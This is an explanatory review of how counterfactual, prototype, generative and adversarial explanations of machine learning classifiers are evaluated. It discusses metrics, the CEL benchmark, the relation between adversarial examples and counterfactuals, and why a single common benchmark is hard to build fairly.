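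The Fréchet distance was less reliable on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The gradient method got a better (lower) score than the generative one, 50 to 91, although people found the target digit harder to recognise in its images. The other scores could also be misleading for single images. A nearly black image got a better IM2 than a recognisable 8, presumably because it contained little to reconstruct.

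IM2 also depends on the range of the pixel values. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same MNIST counterfactuals twice, with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and from 0 to 1, training new scoring models for each range. In the first range, IM2 × 100 was 0.53 for the guided method and 0.17 for the generative one. In the second, the values were 1.94 and 1.47. The generative method had the lower, better score both times, but if one paper had reported 0.53 for the guided method and another 1.47 for the generative one, the guided method would have seemed better. Two published papers did use different ranges and reported IM2 values about ten times apart, a difference that Hvilshøj and colleagues attribute partly to the ranges.

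Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed the oracle score as a remedy, assuming that tiny, adversarial-like changes work only on the model they were made for. The score ranked the generative method first on every dataset, but its values depend heavily on the oracle. When the researchers switched to the second pixel range and trained a new oracle, the gradient method's score on MNIST fell from 73% to 48%, although the counterfactuals hadn't changed.

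The oracle score can also penalise a faithful explanation. For the classifier that detected wolves by the snow around them, a counterfactual that replaces the snow with grass would correctly show that the classifier relies on snow. But an oracle trained on more varied photographs would still label the image a wolf, so the counterfactual would score poorly.

If a dataset has several labels, researchers can train a separate classifier for each and check which predictions a counterfactual changes. Hvilshøj and colleagues call this the Label Variation Score. The generative method's counterfactuals for makeup also changed the lipstick predictions, as one would expect, but had little effect on the smiling predictions. This is more informative than a single number because a developer can see which concepts changed and judge whether they should have.

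The scores agreed with each other only on an artificial version of MNIST, in which a few coloured pixels in the corner, not the digit, determined the label. The generative method changed only the corner, while the other two also changed the digit. Hvilshøj and colleagues knew which pixels determined the label in this dataset, but on the photographs they had to judge by eye.

### More than 100 correct answers for one person

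We can easily check whether a counterfactual is true by running the model on the changed input, but it is much harder to decide which true counterfactual a person should receive. For example, in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied a common type of black-box model to the German Credit dataset, which describes each person by 20 features, and found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every person.

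Such numbers are not surprising, because 20 features can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and changing the features in many of these combinations may move the input across the decision boundary. The resulting explanations don't contradict each other. A model might approve an applicant if she earned more, if she borrowed less, or if she lived at another address.

One way to try to restore a single right answer is to accept only the closest counterfactual. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues did this in their test of language models, but the validity of their answer key depended on their distance measure. In the law student example, each distance measure gave a different closest counterfactual, and nothing about the network showed which measure was right.

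Bordt and colleagues compare evaluating explanations to clustering, which sorts data into groups when nobody knows the correct groups. Tests can exclude unreasonable methods, such as those that ignore the model, but they can't show that one of two reasonable explanations is "more correct".

How much this matters depends on who chooses the counterfactual. A developer debugging a model can look at many and learn something from each. A bank that has to justify a rejection has different interests, and could show the applicant the counterfactual about her income but leave out the one about her address, without telling her anything false. Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind can't serve their legal purpose when the two sides' interests conflict.

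People given several counterfactuals are less likely to miss the one they need, but researchers must decide how the counterfactuals should differ. Laugel and colleagues found three approaches in the literature. Some methods vary the trade-off between criteria, some look for counterfactuals that are far apart in the data, and others suggest different actions, such as raising a value in one counterfactual and lowering it in another. A set that is diverse in one of these ways may not be diverse in the others, so evaluators have no single correct set to compare it with.

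### The CEL benchmark

Even without a single right answer, researchers can compare counterfactual methods under the same conditions. Papers have often used different data, models and versions of the same score, so a better result might come from the set-up instead of the method. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library and benchmark that removes these differences. It covers 14 methods and 18 datasets, mostly tables from fields such as finance. Ten of the methods explain single predictions, and the other four look for changes that work for a whole dataset or for groups of people.

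CEL standardises how researchers prepare and split the data, which models they explain, which features a method may change, and how they calculate each score. Every method explains the same predictions in five rounds with different training and test data. CEL measures a counterfactual's realism by its log-density, the logarithm of its likelihood under a normalising flow, a kind of generative model that can calculate likelihoods.

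No method did best on every measure. Among those that explain single predictions, CCHVAE and PPCEF, which both use generative models, produced counterfactuals that nearly always changed the prediction and had high log-density. CADEX, which adapts a technique for making adversarial examples, found the closest counterfactuals, but they were less realistic. DiCE changed the fewest features. SACE, which builds counterfactuals from known cases, moved much further from the original input than the others. Average computing time ranged from 12 seconds for CCHVAE to 474 seconds for CEGP.

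The trade-off was sharper for counterfactuals that cover many people at once. AReS, which looks for one rule for the whole population, changed the prediction for only 17% of cases in a census dataset. For counterfactuals that cover groups, GLANCE succeeded far more often than T-CREx, but T-CREx's successful counterfactuals were closer and more realistic.

These comparisons are fairer than earlier ones, but each still depends on benchmark choices that apply to every method, such as how to measure realism. PPCEF is built on a normalising flow, so it should score well when realism is measured with one, and two of CEL's authors helped to develop PPCEF. In their conclusions, Furman and colleagues credit SACE with the strongest adherence to the data, a property they elsewhere associate with a measure of how much a case looks like an outlier. Which method is most realistic therefore seems to depend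 on the measure.

Standardising also doesn't determine how to weigh the scores against each other. An applicant might prefer one large change to three small ones, or the reverse. Furman and colleagues advise choosing a method according to the application. The scores also don't measure what a counterfactual reveals. A counterfactual showing that a model depends on age can get the same scores as one showing that it depends on income, although an auditor would learn much more from the first.

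### The case against image quality and small changes

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on image counterfactuals has optimised the wrong things. Image editing aims for high image quality, but an explanation should show what a classifier uses. A low-quality image that clearly reveals a classifier's reliance on the background is therefore more valuable than a high-quality one that doesn't.

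They object to small changes for a different reason. Suppose a classifier is almost undecided about whether a person is smiling. A faint mixture of unrelated pixel changes may be enough to change its decision, but a viewer would learn more from a larger, clearer change to the mouth. Requiring the changed image to be realistic does not fully solve the problem, because a classifier can have local quirks among realistic images too. The smallest realistic change may exploit one of these quirks and show nothing about how the classifier usually behaves.

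Bender and colleagues replace both targets with three criteria from earlier work on expert systems.

*Fidelity* here means faithfulness, whereas Vaeth and colleagues use it to mean realism. To test it, the researchers train a copy of the explained classifier to imitate it, starting from different random weights. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful counterfactuals that also change the copy's prediction. This avoids the oracle score's problem with the wolf classifier, because a copy of that classifier should also rely on snow. A second measure, the dominant rate, compares how often the counterfactuals change the most important feature with how often that feature dominates the classifier's decision.

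*Understandability* means that few meaningful features change. If Δ lists the changes in features such as hair colour or glasses, the score is

sparsity = 1 − (average of the other changes / largest change)

If one feature changes by 0.8 and the others by 0.2 on average, sparsity is 0.75.

*Sufficiency* means that the counterfactuals together give enough information to act on. The researchers generate two counterfactuals per image and compute

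diversity = 1 − cosine similarity of Δ₁ and Δ₂

which is 0 if both make the same changes and 1 if they change entirely different features.

*Gain* measures whether explanations help repair a classifier. A simulated user who knows the truth looks at the counterfactuals and corrects the training data. The researchers then retrain the classifier and test it on data without the misleading cue. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the error rate halves from 40% to 20%, so the gain is 50%.

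Calculating these scores requires knowing the features behind an image, called latent variables. Bender and colleagues had to estimate these with other classifiers for photographs. They knew them directly only for Square, an artificial dataset in which four numbers determine each image: the brightness of a square, the brightness of its background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The classifier should rely on the square's brightness, but in the training data this is correlated with the brightness of the much larger background, so the classifier learned to use the background. The table compares three earlier diffusion methods with SCE, the researchers' own method. All values are percentages.

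| Score | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 3.4 | 31.9 | 24.0 | 100.0 |
| Non-adversarial rate | 100.0 | 28.4 | 36.7 | 96.1 |
| Dominant rate | 36.7 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 103.9 |
| Sparsity | 99.5 | 92.0 | 87.9 | 95.4 |
| Diversity | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 95.5 |
| Gain | 0.0 | 9.3 | −3.3 | 93.4 |

SCE was the only method that reliably changed the background. It also uses a diffusion model, but it searches on a smoothed copy of the classifier, which has fewer local quirks, and prevents each new counterfactual from repeating earlier changes.

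The result on Square is clear, but some of the scores need careful interpretation. ACE has the best non-adversarial rate and sparsity despite changing the prediction in only 3.4% of cases, because these scores ignore failed attempts. Ignoring failures also helps SCE in an experiment on smiling faces. Its non-adversarial rate was 92.6%, but it succeeded on only 81% of the images, so 75% of all attempts changed both the classifier's prediction and the copy's. The corresponding figure for ACE was 97%, and DiME and FastDiME also did better than SCE. The non-adversarial rate may also favour SCE because SCE searches on one copy of the classifier and the rate is calculated with another.

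Gain is more convincing, because a method can't raise it just by making realistic images or small changes. Bender and colleagues added a copyright tag to photographs so that it correlated with smiling. DiME changed the prediction in 88.5% of cases, but its gain was only 3.0%, compared with 69.6% for SCE. On tissue images, where the misleading cue was the hospital, SCE's lead was much smaller, with a gain of 22.0% compared with 16.3% for FastDiME. However, the simulated user always has the correct answer, while a real person might overlook what a counterfactual has changed.

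The researchers also removed SCE's components one at a time on Square. Without the diffusion model, its gain fell from 93.4% to 32.8%, and fewer than half of its successful counterfactuals also worked on the copy. Realism therefore seems very important for keeping the search away from adversarial changes, even if it is a poor measure of how much the finished picture explains.

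## Adversarial examples as explanations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong. An attacker can find one with the same search that produces counterfactual explanations. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, ask why the same search can explain a loan decision but produces only a baffling mistake when applied to a photograph.

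Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives a test case in which a woman applies for a loan through a bank's website. The site asks for her age, salary, capital, open loans and number of pets, and the bank's model rejects her. An ordinary counterfactual explanation is that the model would have approved her if her salary had been €5,000 higher and she had had one open loan fewer. It would also have approved her if she had declared two more pets than she has, which the bank probably wouldn't check. Freiesleben calls the false declaration an adversarial example, although, like the counterfactual, it is a small change to the input that changes the output.

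### Three accounts of the difference

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but they saw two differences. Attackers typically use distance functions that favour tiny changes to many variables, whereas a good explanation changes only a few. Adversarial images also don't come from the space of real images, so they don't describe a possible world. Neither difference applies to the pets example, because the applicant changes one feature by a modest amount and many people have two more pets than she does.

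Browne and Swift reject both differences. They answer the argument about distance with an attack by Su and colleagues (2019) that is limited to changing one pixel. This was enough to make the network choose at least one other class for most of the images tested. The change is as sparse as possible and people can see it, but it explains nothing. Browne and Swift answer the argument about possible worlds by pointing out that adversarial images still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed with a poor camera, though they concede that such patterns would be unlikely to occur by chance.

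Their own answer is that it depends on whether the altered features mean anything to people. A change in income is informative because people know what income is and can judge whether it should affect a loan, whereas they have no basis for judging a change in the redness of one pixel. On this account, the explanation that cites pets is a good one, since anyone can understand it and object to it. But the account doesn't explain why the false declaration is a trick.

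Freiesleben also doubts that meaning marks the boundary. Researchers have built attacks on tables of meaningful features by asking experts which features are irrelevant to the decision and altering those. His main argument is about an imaginary classifier that is always right. One could still search for counterfactuals, and might turn a handwritten 3 into a similar-looking 9 that the classifier correctly labels as a 9. But this classifier has no adversarial examples, because it never makes a mistake. The two concepts must therefore differ by definition:

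- x′ is a *counterfactual* to x if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and no other input with a different output is closer to x.
- x′ is *adversarial* to x if f(x′) ≠ f(x), the distance from x is below some limit ε, and f(x′) is not the true label of x′.

A counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original input because unnecessary changes mislead the reader. Suppose an applicant would get the loan with a higher salary, but she sees a counterfactual that also changes her gender. If gender makes no difference to the model, the counterfactual wrongly suggests that it does, and leaving gender unchanged would give a closer input. Closeness matters less to attackers, since an altered input that is slightly further away still works. Freiesleben considers it the less important of the two conditions.

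As expected, the application with two more pets is an adversarial example under his definition if the original rejection was correct. The extra pets wouldn't make the applicant more likely to repay, so approving her would be a mistake. The same input can also be a counterfactual if no smaller change would get her the loan, so adversarial examples and counterfactuals overlap.

The weak point of this definition is that it depends on the true label. Browne and Swift observe that when an institution uses a prediction to decide what happens to someone, there is no ground truth independent of the decision. If the bank rejects the applicant, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid. If the rejection was wrong, the false declaration would have led to the right decision and would no longer count as adversarial. Freiesleben accepts that true labels are often expensive or unknown. He suggests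 defining adversarial changes as small changes to features that affect the prediction but have no causal effect on the real outcome. This definition applies to the pets example even if nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid. It is much harder to apply to pixels, because there may be no sensible causal model of individual pixels.

Whether an input is adversarial depends on facts about the world, while a faithful explanation only has to be right about the model. The explanation "You would have got the loan with two more pets" can therefore be both adversarial and faithful. A bank that wants to fix its model would probably learn more from it than from an explanation about salary.

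Freiesleben also explains why the search usually finds misclassified images when the data are photographs. The training photographs cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and the classes lie far apart within it. The nearest input with a different output is therefore likely to lie outside the region the training data covers, where the classifier is unreliable, even if the image looks realistic. Such inputs are less common in tables with a few meaningful columns.

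### When the two kinds of method give the same answer

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the search methods mathematically. They assumed that near the input the model behaves like a weighted sum, f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. The shortest change that moves the score to a target s is then

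change = w × (s − f(x)) / ‖w‖²

Suppose the model has two features with weights 3 and 4, the current score is −5 and the target is 0. Then ‖w‖² is 9 + 16 = 25, and each feature changes by 5/25 of its weight, which is 0.6 for the first and 0.8 for the second. This raises the score by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, from −5 to 0.

DeepFool, a popular attack, repeats this step until the output changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack moves the input by c × w, where c is a setting, so it gives the same result if c is 0.2. Wachter and colleagues' method gives

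change = w × (s − f(x)) / (λ + ‖w‖²)

where λ is now the weight on distance, not on the wrong output. Pawelczyk and colleagues name a particular λ at which the methods match exactly, but their derivation drops a factor of 1/λ. With the factor restored, the match is exact only in the limit as λ shrinks to zero. The main conclusion survives, because with suitable settings the explanation method and both attacks find practically the same input.

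For other settings, they prove an upper limit on how far apart the results can be. For Wachter and colleagues' method and DeepFool it is

distance ≤ ‖ (I − wwᵀ / (λ + ‖w‖²)) (s − f(x)) / λ + I f(x) / ‖w‖² ‖ × ‖w‖

where I is the identity matrix. They checked the limits on three real datasets and found no violations. This is weak evidence of similarity, because the limit can be extremely loose. In the example with weights 3 and 4, setting λ to 0.1 puts the two results about 0.004 apart, while the formula allows a distance of 249.

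They also compared two methods that use a generator, C-CHVAE for counterfactuals and NAE for attacks. Both look for the smallest change to the generator's latent code that changes the classifier's output. If they share a generator and no feature has to stay fixed, their objectives are identical. The searches may still stop at different points, but their results can be at most L(r₁ + r₂) apart, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances the searches move in latent space and L is the largest factor by which the generator can stretch a distance.

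The more informative experiment measured whether the methods change the same features. It used three datasets: German Credit; Adult, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year; and COMPAS, where it predicts whether to release a defendant on bail. The table gives average rank correlations for small neural networks on two of these datasets. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the features' changes in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

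| Attack | Wachter's method (COMPAS) | C-CHVAE (COMPAS) | Wachter's method (Adult) | C-CHVAE (Adult) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| NAE | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

Whether a method uses a generator matters more here than whether its inventors meant it for explanation or attack. Wachter and colleagues' explanation method resembles the DeepFool attack much more than it resembles C-CHVAE, an explanation method that uses a generator. C-CHVAE and NAE agree almost perfectly, but this is less surprising given that the researchers had NAE use C-CHVAE's generator instead of training its own, as it normally does.

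Pawelczyk and colleagues ask how a decision maker could tell an attack from an explanation. Under Freiesleben's definition, the difference depends on the true label of the input that the search method finds. The method doesn't use that label, so it can't distinguish the two. In their experiments, Pawelczyk and colleagues required an "adversarial example" only to change the model's output, not to make it wrong. The results show that the methods are similar, but the concepts could still differ.

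### Cues that models use and people do not

Freiesleben describes a classifier that reads handwritten digits for a postal service. A counterfactual shows that the classifier distinguishes a six from a five largely by the line at the lower left, as a person would. An adversarial example shows that scattered dots around a zero make the classifier output "5". This reveals something a person would be unlikely to think of checking, but it doesn't show why the dots matter. They may resemble a pattern that distinguishes fives in the training data, or their effect may be an accident of this particular network.

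*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many adversarial changes exploit real patterns, which it calls non-robust features. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the feature h(x) be some measurement of the image x. The feature is useful if the average of y × h(x) is clearly above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. Suppose h(x) is always +1 or −1 and matches the label on 80% of images. The average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If an invisible change can always flip h(x), an attacker can make it mismatch the label on every image. The worst-case average is then −1, so the feature is useful but not robust.

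To show that such features exist, they took a training image, say of a dog, and altered it imperceptibly until a standard classifier labelled it "cat". They relabelled it "cat" and altered and relabelled the rest of the training set in the same way, so the labels looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. In one version, they picked the new labels at random. In the other, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so anything a person could see in the images pointed to the wrong answer.

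In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 (Ilyas and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 (Crawford and colleagues) | Restricted ImageNet (Ilyas and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
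| Altered, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. Only the invisible alterations connected the new classifiers' training images with their labels, so the alterations must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images. Adversarial examples also often fool models other than the one they were made for. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to networks learning similar non-robust features from similar data. In a test of five architectures, those that learned more from the altered images were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original network.

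Earlier theories treated adversarial examples as quirks of the model. Freiesleben summarises several of these theories. One holds that adversarial examples lie in pockets of the input space where real data is very rare, and another that the decision boundary is tilted so that it passes close to the data. Ilyas and colleagues don't rule out such causes, and they mention that Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier can't learn anything useful about ordinary images.

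Crawford and colleagues call examples of this kind adversarial bugs and tried to measure how common they are. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights, then compared the copies' average outputs for the original and altered images. They scaled the difference so that a score of 1 equals the difference between real images from the two classes involved. A score close to 0 suggests a bug, because the alteration affects the attacked network but hardly affects its copies.

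The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. An attack's size is the largest change it makes to any pixel value, and 1/255 is a single step of brightness. Sharpness-aware training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights.

| Size of change | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
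| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Both views are therefore right about some adversarial examples. Very faint attacks mostly exploit bugs, while stronger ones almost always change something that the copies also respond to. Sharpness-aware training roughly halved the share of the faintest attacks that exploited bugs, but the average change needed to manipulate the shared features stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. It makes sense to treat bugs and non-robust features as different weaknesses if they respond to different remedies.

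Another check supports the distinction. When the researchers slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured ordinary adversarial images, 95.1% kept the wrong label. Among images designed not to affect the copies, 3.9% kept the wrong label and 85.7% returned to the original one. Crawford and colleagues caution that the two types probably lie on a spectrum. Their copies also had the same architecture as the attacked network, so a shared response could come from the architecture as well as the data.

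It is also unclear how far non-robust features belong to the data. Ilyas and colleagues had made a "robust" training set by keeping only the features that an adversarially trained network used, and ordinary training on it gave some protection against attacks. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained this way was 2.0% accurate under attacks of size 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues report that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took this gap as a sign that robust features alone aren't enough to make a model robust. They argue instead that the newly trained network found non-robust features even in the supposedly robust images, because what counts as a feature depends partly on how a network processes its input.

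Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, we can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Methods that force explanations to look sensible may therefore hide what the model uses. For example, a generator might remove faint patterns from a counterfactual. This does no harm if the patterns exploit a bug and the viewer wants to know how the classifier usually behaves. But if the patterns are non-robust features, the generator has removed part of the correct explanation.

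### Adversarial changes that people can read

A feature-level adversarial example changes something that people can recognise, such as an object or a texture, instead of a faint pattern of pixels. One method is to design a visible patch, such as the sticker Freiesleben mentions that makes image classifiers output "toaster". Another is to search over a generator's codes, as NAE does, so that the change is more likely to look realistic.

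Suppose someone runs such a search on the classifier that detects wolves by the snow around them, looking for a patch that changes the output from "husky" to "wolf". If the best patches are white and grainy, a viewer might guess that the classifier responds to snow. She can test this by pasting part of a real photograph of snow into several pictures of huskies. If the output changes to "wolf" each time, she has good evidence for her guess, and that evidence doesn't depend on what the generator may have added. If only the synthesised patch works, she has probably misread it.

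Browne and Swift also imagine describing the change in terms of the network's units. An explanation might be that the network would have labelled a building as a car if a unit that usually responds to hubcaps had been more active. They stress that this example is contrived. Some units respond to several unrelated things, such as cats, foxes and cars, and an explanation based on such a unit would mean little to a reader.

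Recent work also uses attacks to make ordinary counterfactual images. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CECAS, which starts from a standard attack that repeatedly shifts the pixels towards a target class. At each step, a diffusion model first adds noise to the image and removes it again, which filters out meaningless patterns before the classifier receives the image. A second network is meant to separate the causes of the label from spurious factors that merely occur with it, and the search objective includes a penalty for changing the spurious ones. A final stage restores the parts of the photograph that didn't need to change.

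Qiao and colleagues argue that for a model that reads traffic signs, changing what is on the sign is more informative than changing its shape. They acknowledge that the model may rely on spurious factors but consider changes to these factors less useful as explanations. This is reasonable for someone who wants advice on what to change in the real world, but it is a serious drawback for someone debugging the model. Snow is a spurious factor for the wolf classifier, so CECAS is meant to keep the snow and alter the animal, even though the classifier uses the snow. The researchers report a better balance of flip rate, sparsity, closeness and realism than earlier methods, but none of these scores would reveal that the explanation leaves out the snow.

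### Success rate, size, transfer and readability

*Success rate* is the share of attacks that produce the wrong output the attacker wanted, or any wrong output if the attack has no target. It depends on the model. When Crawford and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255, the standard network classified only 0.7% of the attacked images correctly, while the adversarially trained one classified 61.6% correctly. The attack was the same, so the difference reflects how vulnerable the networks are, not how well the altered images explain them. An attack can also succeed without helping anyone understand the network. The one-pixel attack often succeeds, but people learn almost nothing from the pixel about how the network recognises objects.

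The size of a change depends on how one measures it. Changing one pixel by 100 steps of brightness and changing 10,000 pixels by one step each both have a Euclidean distance of 100, but only the single-pixel change is visible. Attackers usually prefer small changes because they want to avoid notice. People have to see what changed in an explanation, so a change with a better score for size can be a worse explanation.

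*Transfer* is the share of adversarial examples that also fool other models. It helps to separate bugs from features that several networks have learned, but it has the same limitation as the oracle score for counterfactuals. Someone about to deploy a model needs to know about its bugs even if no other network shares them. Freiesleben also notes that examples further from the decision boundary tend to transfer better, so a method can improve its transfer score by making larger changes.

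*Readability*, or how easily people can name what changed, comes closest to what an explanation needs, but on its own it measures only plausibility. A stricter test is to plant a flaw in the model and check whether people can identify it from the altered images. Without a planted flaw, evaluators can check whether people correctly predict the model's next mistakes. Someone who learns that a rejected applicant would have done better by declaring two more pets can predict the same of other rejected applicants, and the bank can test this on its own records. A single altered pixel doesn't suggest any such prediction.

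## The argument against a common benchmark

A benchmark is a shared test for ranking methods, such as ImageNet for image classifiers. A bank that wants to understand its loan model could use a generative, prototype, counterfactual or adversarial explanation, and a benchmark that covered all four would help it choose. The argument that no such benchmark can be fair has four premises.

1. A benchmark ranks methods by one criterion, or by several with fixed weights.
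2. A fair criterion measures how well each method achieves its own aim.
3. The four families of explanation have different aims.
4. No available criterion measures success at all four aims.

If all four are true, no single benchmark built from today's criteria ranks the families fairly.

Several papers defend parts of this argument. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, hold that a metric can reasonably be used to evaluate an explanation only if the two have compatible goals. *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush* (2023) extends this point to whole categories, arguing that counterfactual methods answer "Why not something else?" and therefore don't belong in the same category as feature attribution. The paper compares only LIME and SHAP, two attribution methods with the same kind of output.

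### Four explanations of one refused loan

Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant a score,

score = income + ½ × number of pets

with income in units of £10,000, and approves the loan if the score is at least 5. An applicant with an income of £40,000 and no pets, written (4, 0), scores 4, so the model refuses her. Assume that this is the right decision and that pets have no effect on whether people repay. Four methods each return one record.

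- *Counterfactual*: (5, 0). The model would have approved her with an income of £50,000.
- *Adversarial*: (4, 2). The model would have approved her if she had falsely declared two pets.
- *Prototype*: (3.5, 0). A typical refused applicant earns £35,000 and has no pets.
- *Generative*: (9, 2). This is a synthesised ideal applicant, with about as high a score as a realistic record can get.

| Explanation | Changes the decision | Plain distance | Scaled distance | Second model agrees | Score |
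|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual (5, 0) | yes | 1 | 2.5 | yes | 5 |
| Adversarial (4, 2) | yes | 2 | 2 | no | 5 |
| Prototype (3.5, 0) | no | 0.5 | 1.25 | yes | 3.5 |
| Generative (9, 2) | yes | 7 | 14.5 | yes | 10 |

Plain distance adds up the absolute differences from (4, 0). Scaled distance first divides each difference by how much the feature typically varies, here £4,000 for income and one for pets. For the ideal applicant, the scaled distance is 5/0.4 + 2/1 = 14.5.

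Scaling the distance makes the counterfactual and the adversarial example swap places. The smallest change that leads to approval is a higher income by plain distance, but two pets by scaled distance. The false declaration then becomes the counterfactual, although the model and the applicant have not changed.

The prototype is closest by both measures but doesn't change the decision, nor should it, because an applicant whom the model approves would be a poor example of a refusal. A method that shows typical refused applicants therefore has a flip rate of zero by design, however many applicants are tested. The generative explanation has the highest score and by far the largest distance because its method maximises the score without regard to distance.

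The second model approves anyone with an income of at least 5 and ignores pets. It disagrees with the bank's model only about (4, 2), so the oracle score penalises only the adversarial example, even though that is the only explanation that isolates the bank's problem. The counterfactual doesn't involve pets, and the ideal applicant differs from the real one in both features, so it doesn't show whether the pets mattered.

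Combining the scores into one requires choosing weights, and that choice can change which explanation ranks first. Nothing about the bank's model determines which weights are right. Suppose an explanation gets 10 points for changing the decision and 5 points if the second model agrees, and loses points equal to its scaled distance. The counterfactual ranks first with 12.5 points, followed by the adversarial example with 8, the prototype with 3.75 and the ideal applicant with 0.5. If changing the decision earned only 1 point, the prototype would rank first with 3.75, ahead of the counterfactual with 3.5.

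### Leaderboards without a single score

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) propose a leaderboard that ranks systems without weighing their scores against each other, which contradicts the first premise. A system belongs to the first group, called a Pareto front, unless another system is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The procedure then sets this group aside and repeats the comparison among the remaining systems to find the second group, and so on.

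If we apply this procedure to the loan example with three criteria (changing the decision, scaled distance and the second model's agreement), the ideal applicant falls in the second group because the counterfactual matches it on two criteria and beats it on distance. The other three explanations share first place. If we add the model's score as a fourth criterion, the ideal applicant is best on that criterion, so all four share first place. Schuff and colleagues warn that a leaderboard with many scores and few systems can collapse into one group in this way.

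They tested Pareto fronts on HotpotQA, a question-answering test in which a system must also pick out the sentences that support its answer. They had 75 people rate 15 systems, ten real entries and five constructed from the answer key. When ranked on six measures from this study together, including usability and mental effort, eight of the 15 systems shared first place. One of the eight gave random answers alongside the correct supporting sentences. A Pareto front can therefore help people rule out systems, but it may still leave many to choose from.

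Each criterion on its own gave a clear ranking, but the rankings contradicted each other. S2G-large was fourth among the real entries by the leaderboard's official score and third by usability, but last by how often its supporting sentences contained its answer. However, FE2H on ALBERT was the best real entry by all five criteria that Schuff and colleagues compared. The ranking of systems that do the same job sometimes hardly depends on the criterion.

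The first premise is therefore false for benchmarks that report several scores and leave the choice to the reader, as CEL does for counterfactuals. But these benchmarks avoid unfair rankings by not naming an overall winner, so they don't defeat the argument against a common benchmark.

### A task that every method can attempt

The second premise is plausible because a correct explanation can fail a criterion that ignores the method's aim. Wang and Wang show this for two kinds of feature attribution. One kind divides the output among the features, and the other, the gradient, measures how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. For the refused applicant, the first kind gives income 4 and pets 0, which add up to her score of 4. The gradient gives income 1 and pets ½. It fails the common requirement that attributions add up to the output, but it is just as correct about the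 model and, unlike the first kind, shows that pets affect the score.

One objection is that a shared task could be fair to methods with different aims. Suppose the task is to find out whether the bank's model relies on something it shouldn't. Each auditor could see one explanation and say what they think is wrong with the model. Auditors would probably do best with the adversarial example, since it changes only the number of pets. That result would be fair to a prototype method that did worse, even though the method wasn't designed to find flaws.

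In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) offers a principle that supports this objection. He treats explanation methods as means to an end and argues that people should adopt whichever ones further their end. Different methods can serve the same end, and one method can serve several ends. On this view, methods should be judged by the user's aim, and the inventor's aim is relevant only as a hint about where a method might be useful.

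The second premise is too strong. A fair criterion need only measure success at an aim that somebody has and that is stated openly in the benchmark.

Even so, a shared task doesn't produce a ranking that holds for every task, or even for every flaw. Suppose the bank's problem was a clerical error that recorded most refused applicants' incomes as zero. A prototype with an income of zero would reveal the error, while the record with two pets would not. A benchmark containing only one type of flaw would therefore favour the methods suited to finding it.

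### Families that blend

The third premise seems to assume that the families are separate, but they often overlap. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveys 100 counterfactual methods. Some use generative models to keep their counterfactuals realistic, while others start from a real case that had a different outcome. One method that Hvilshøj and colleagues tested pulls its counterfactuals towards typical members of the target class, which makes it partly a prototype method.

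Blended methods still have separate aims, though. Suppose the bank approved an earlier applicant with the record (5.2, 0). From this record, the refused applicant can learn both what would have got her the loan and what an approved applicant looks like. It suits the first purpose because it is close to her own record, but it suits the second only if it resembles most approved applicants, who may earn far more than £52,000. A method that uses real cases as counterfactuals has to compromise between closeness and typicality, and an evaluator still needs both criteria to judge the result.

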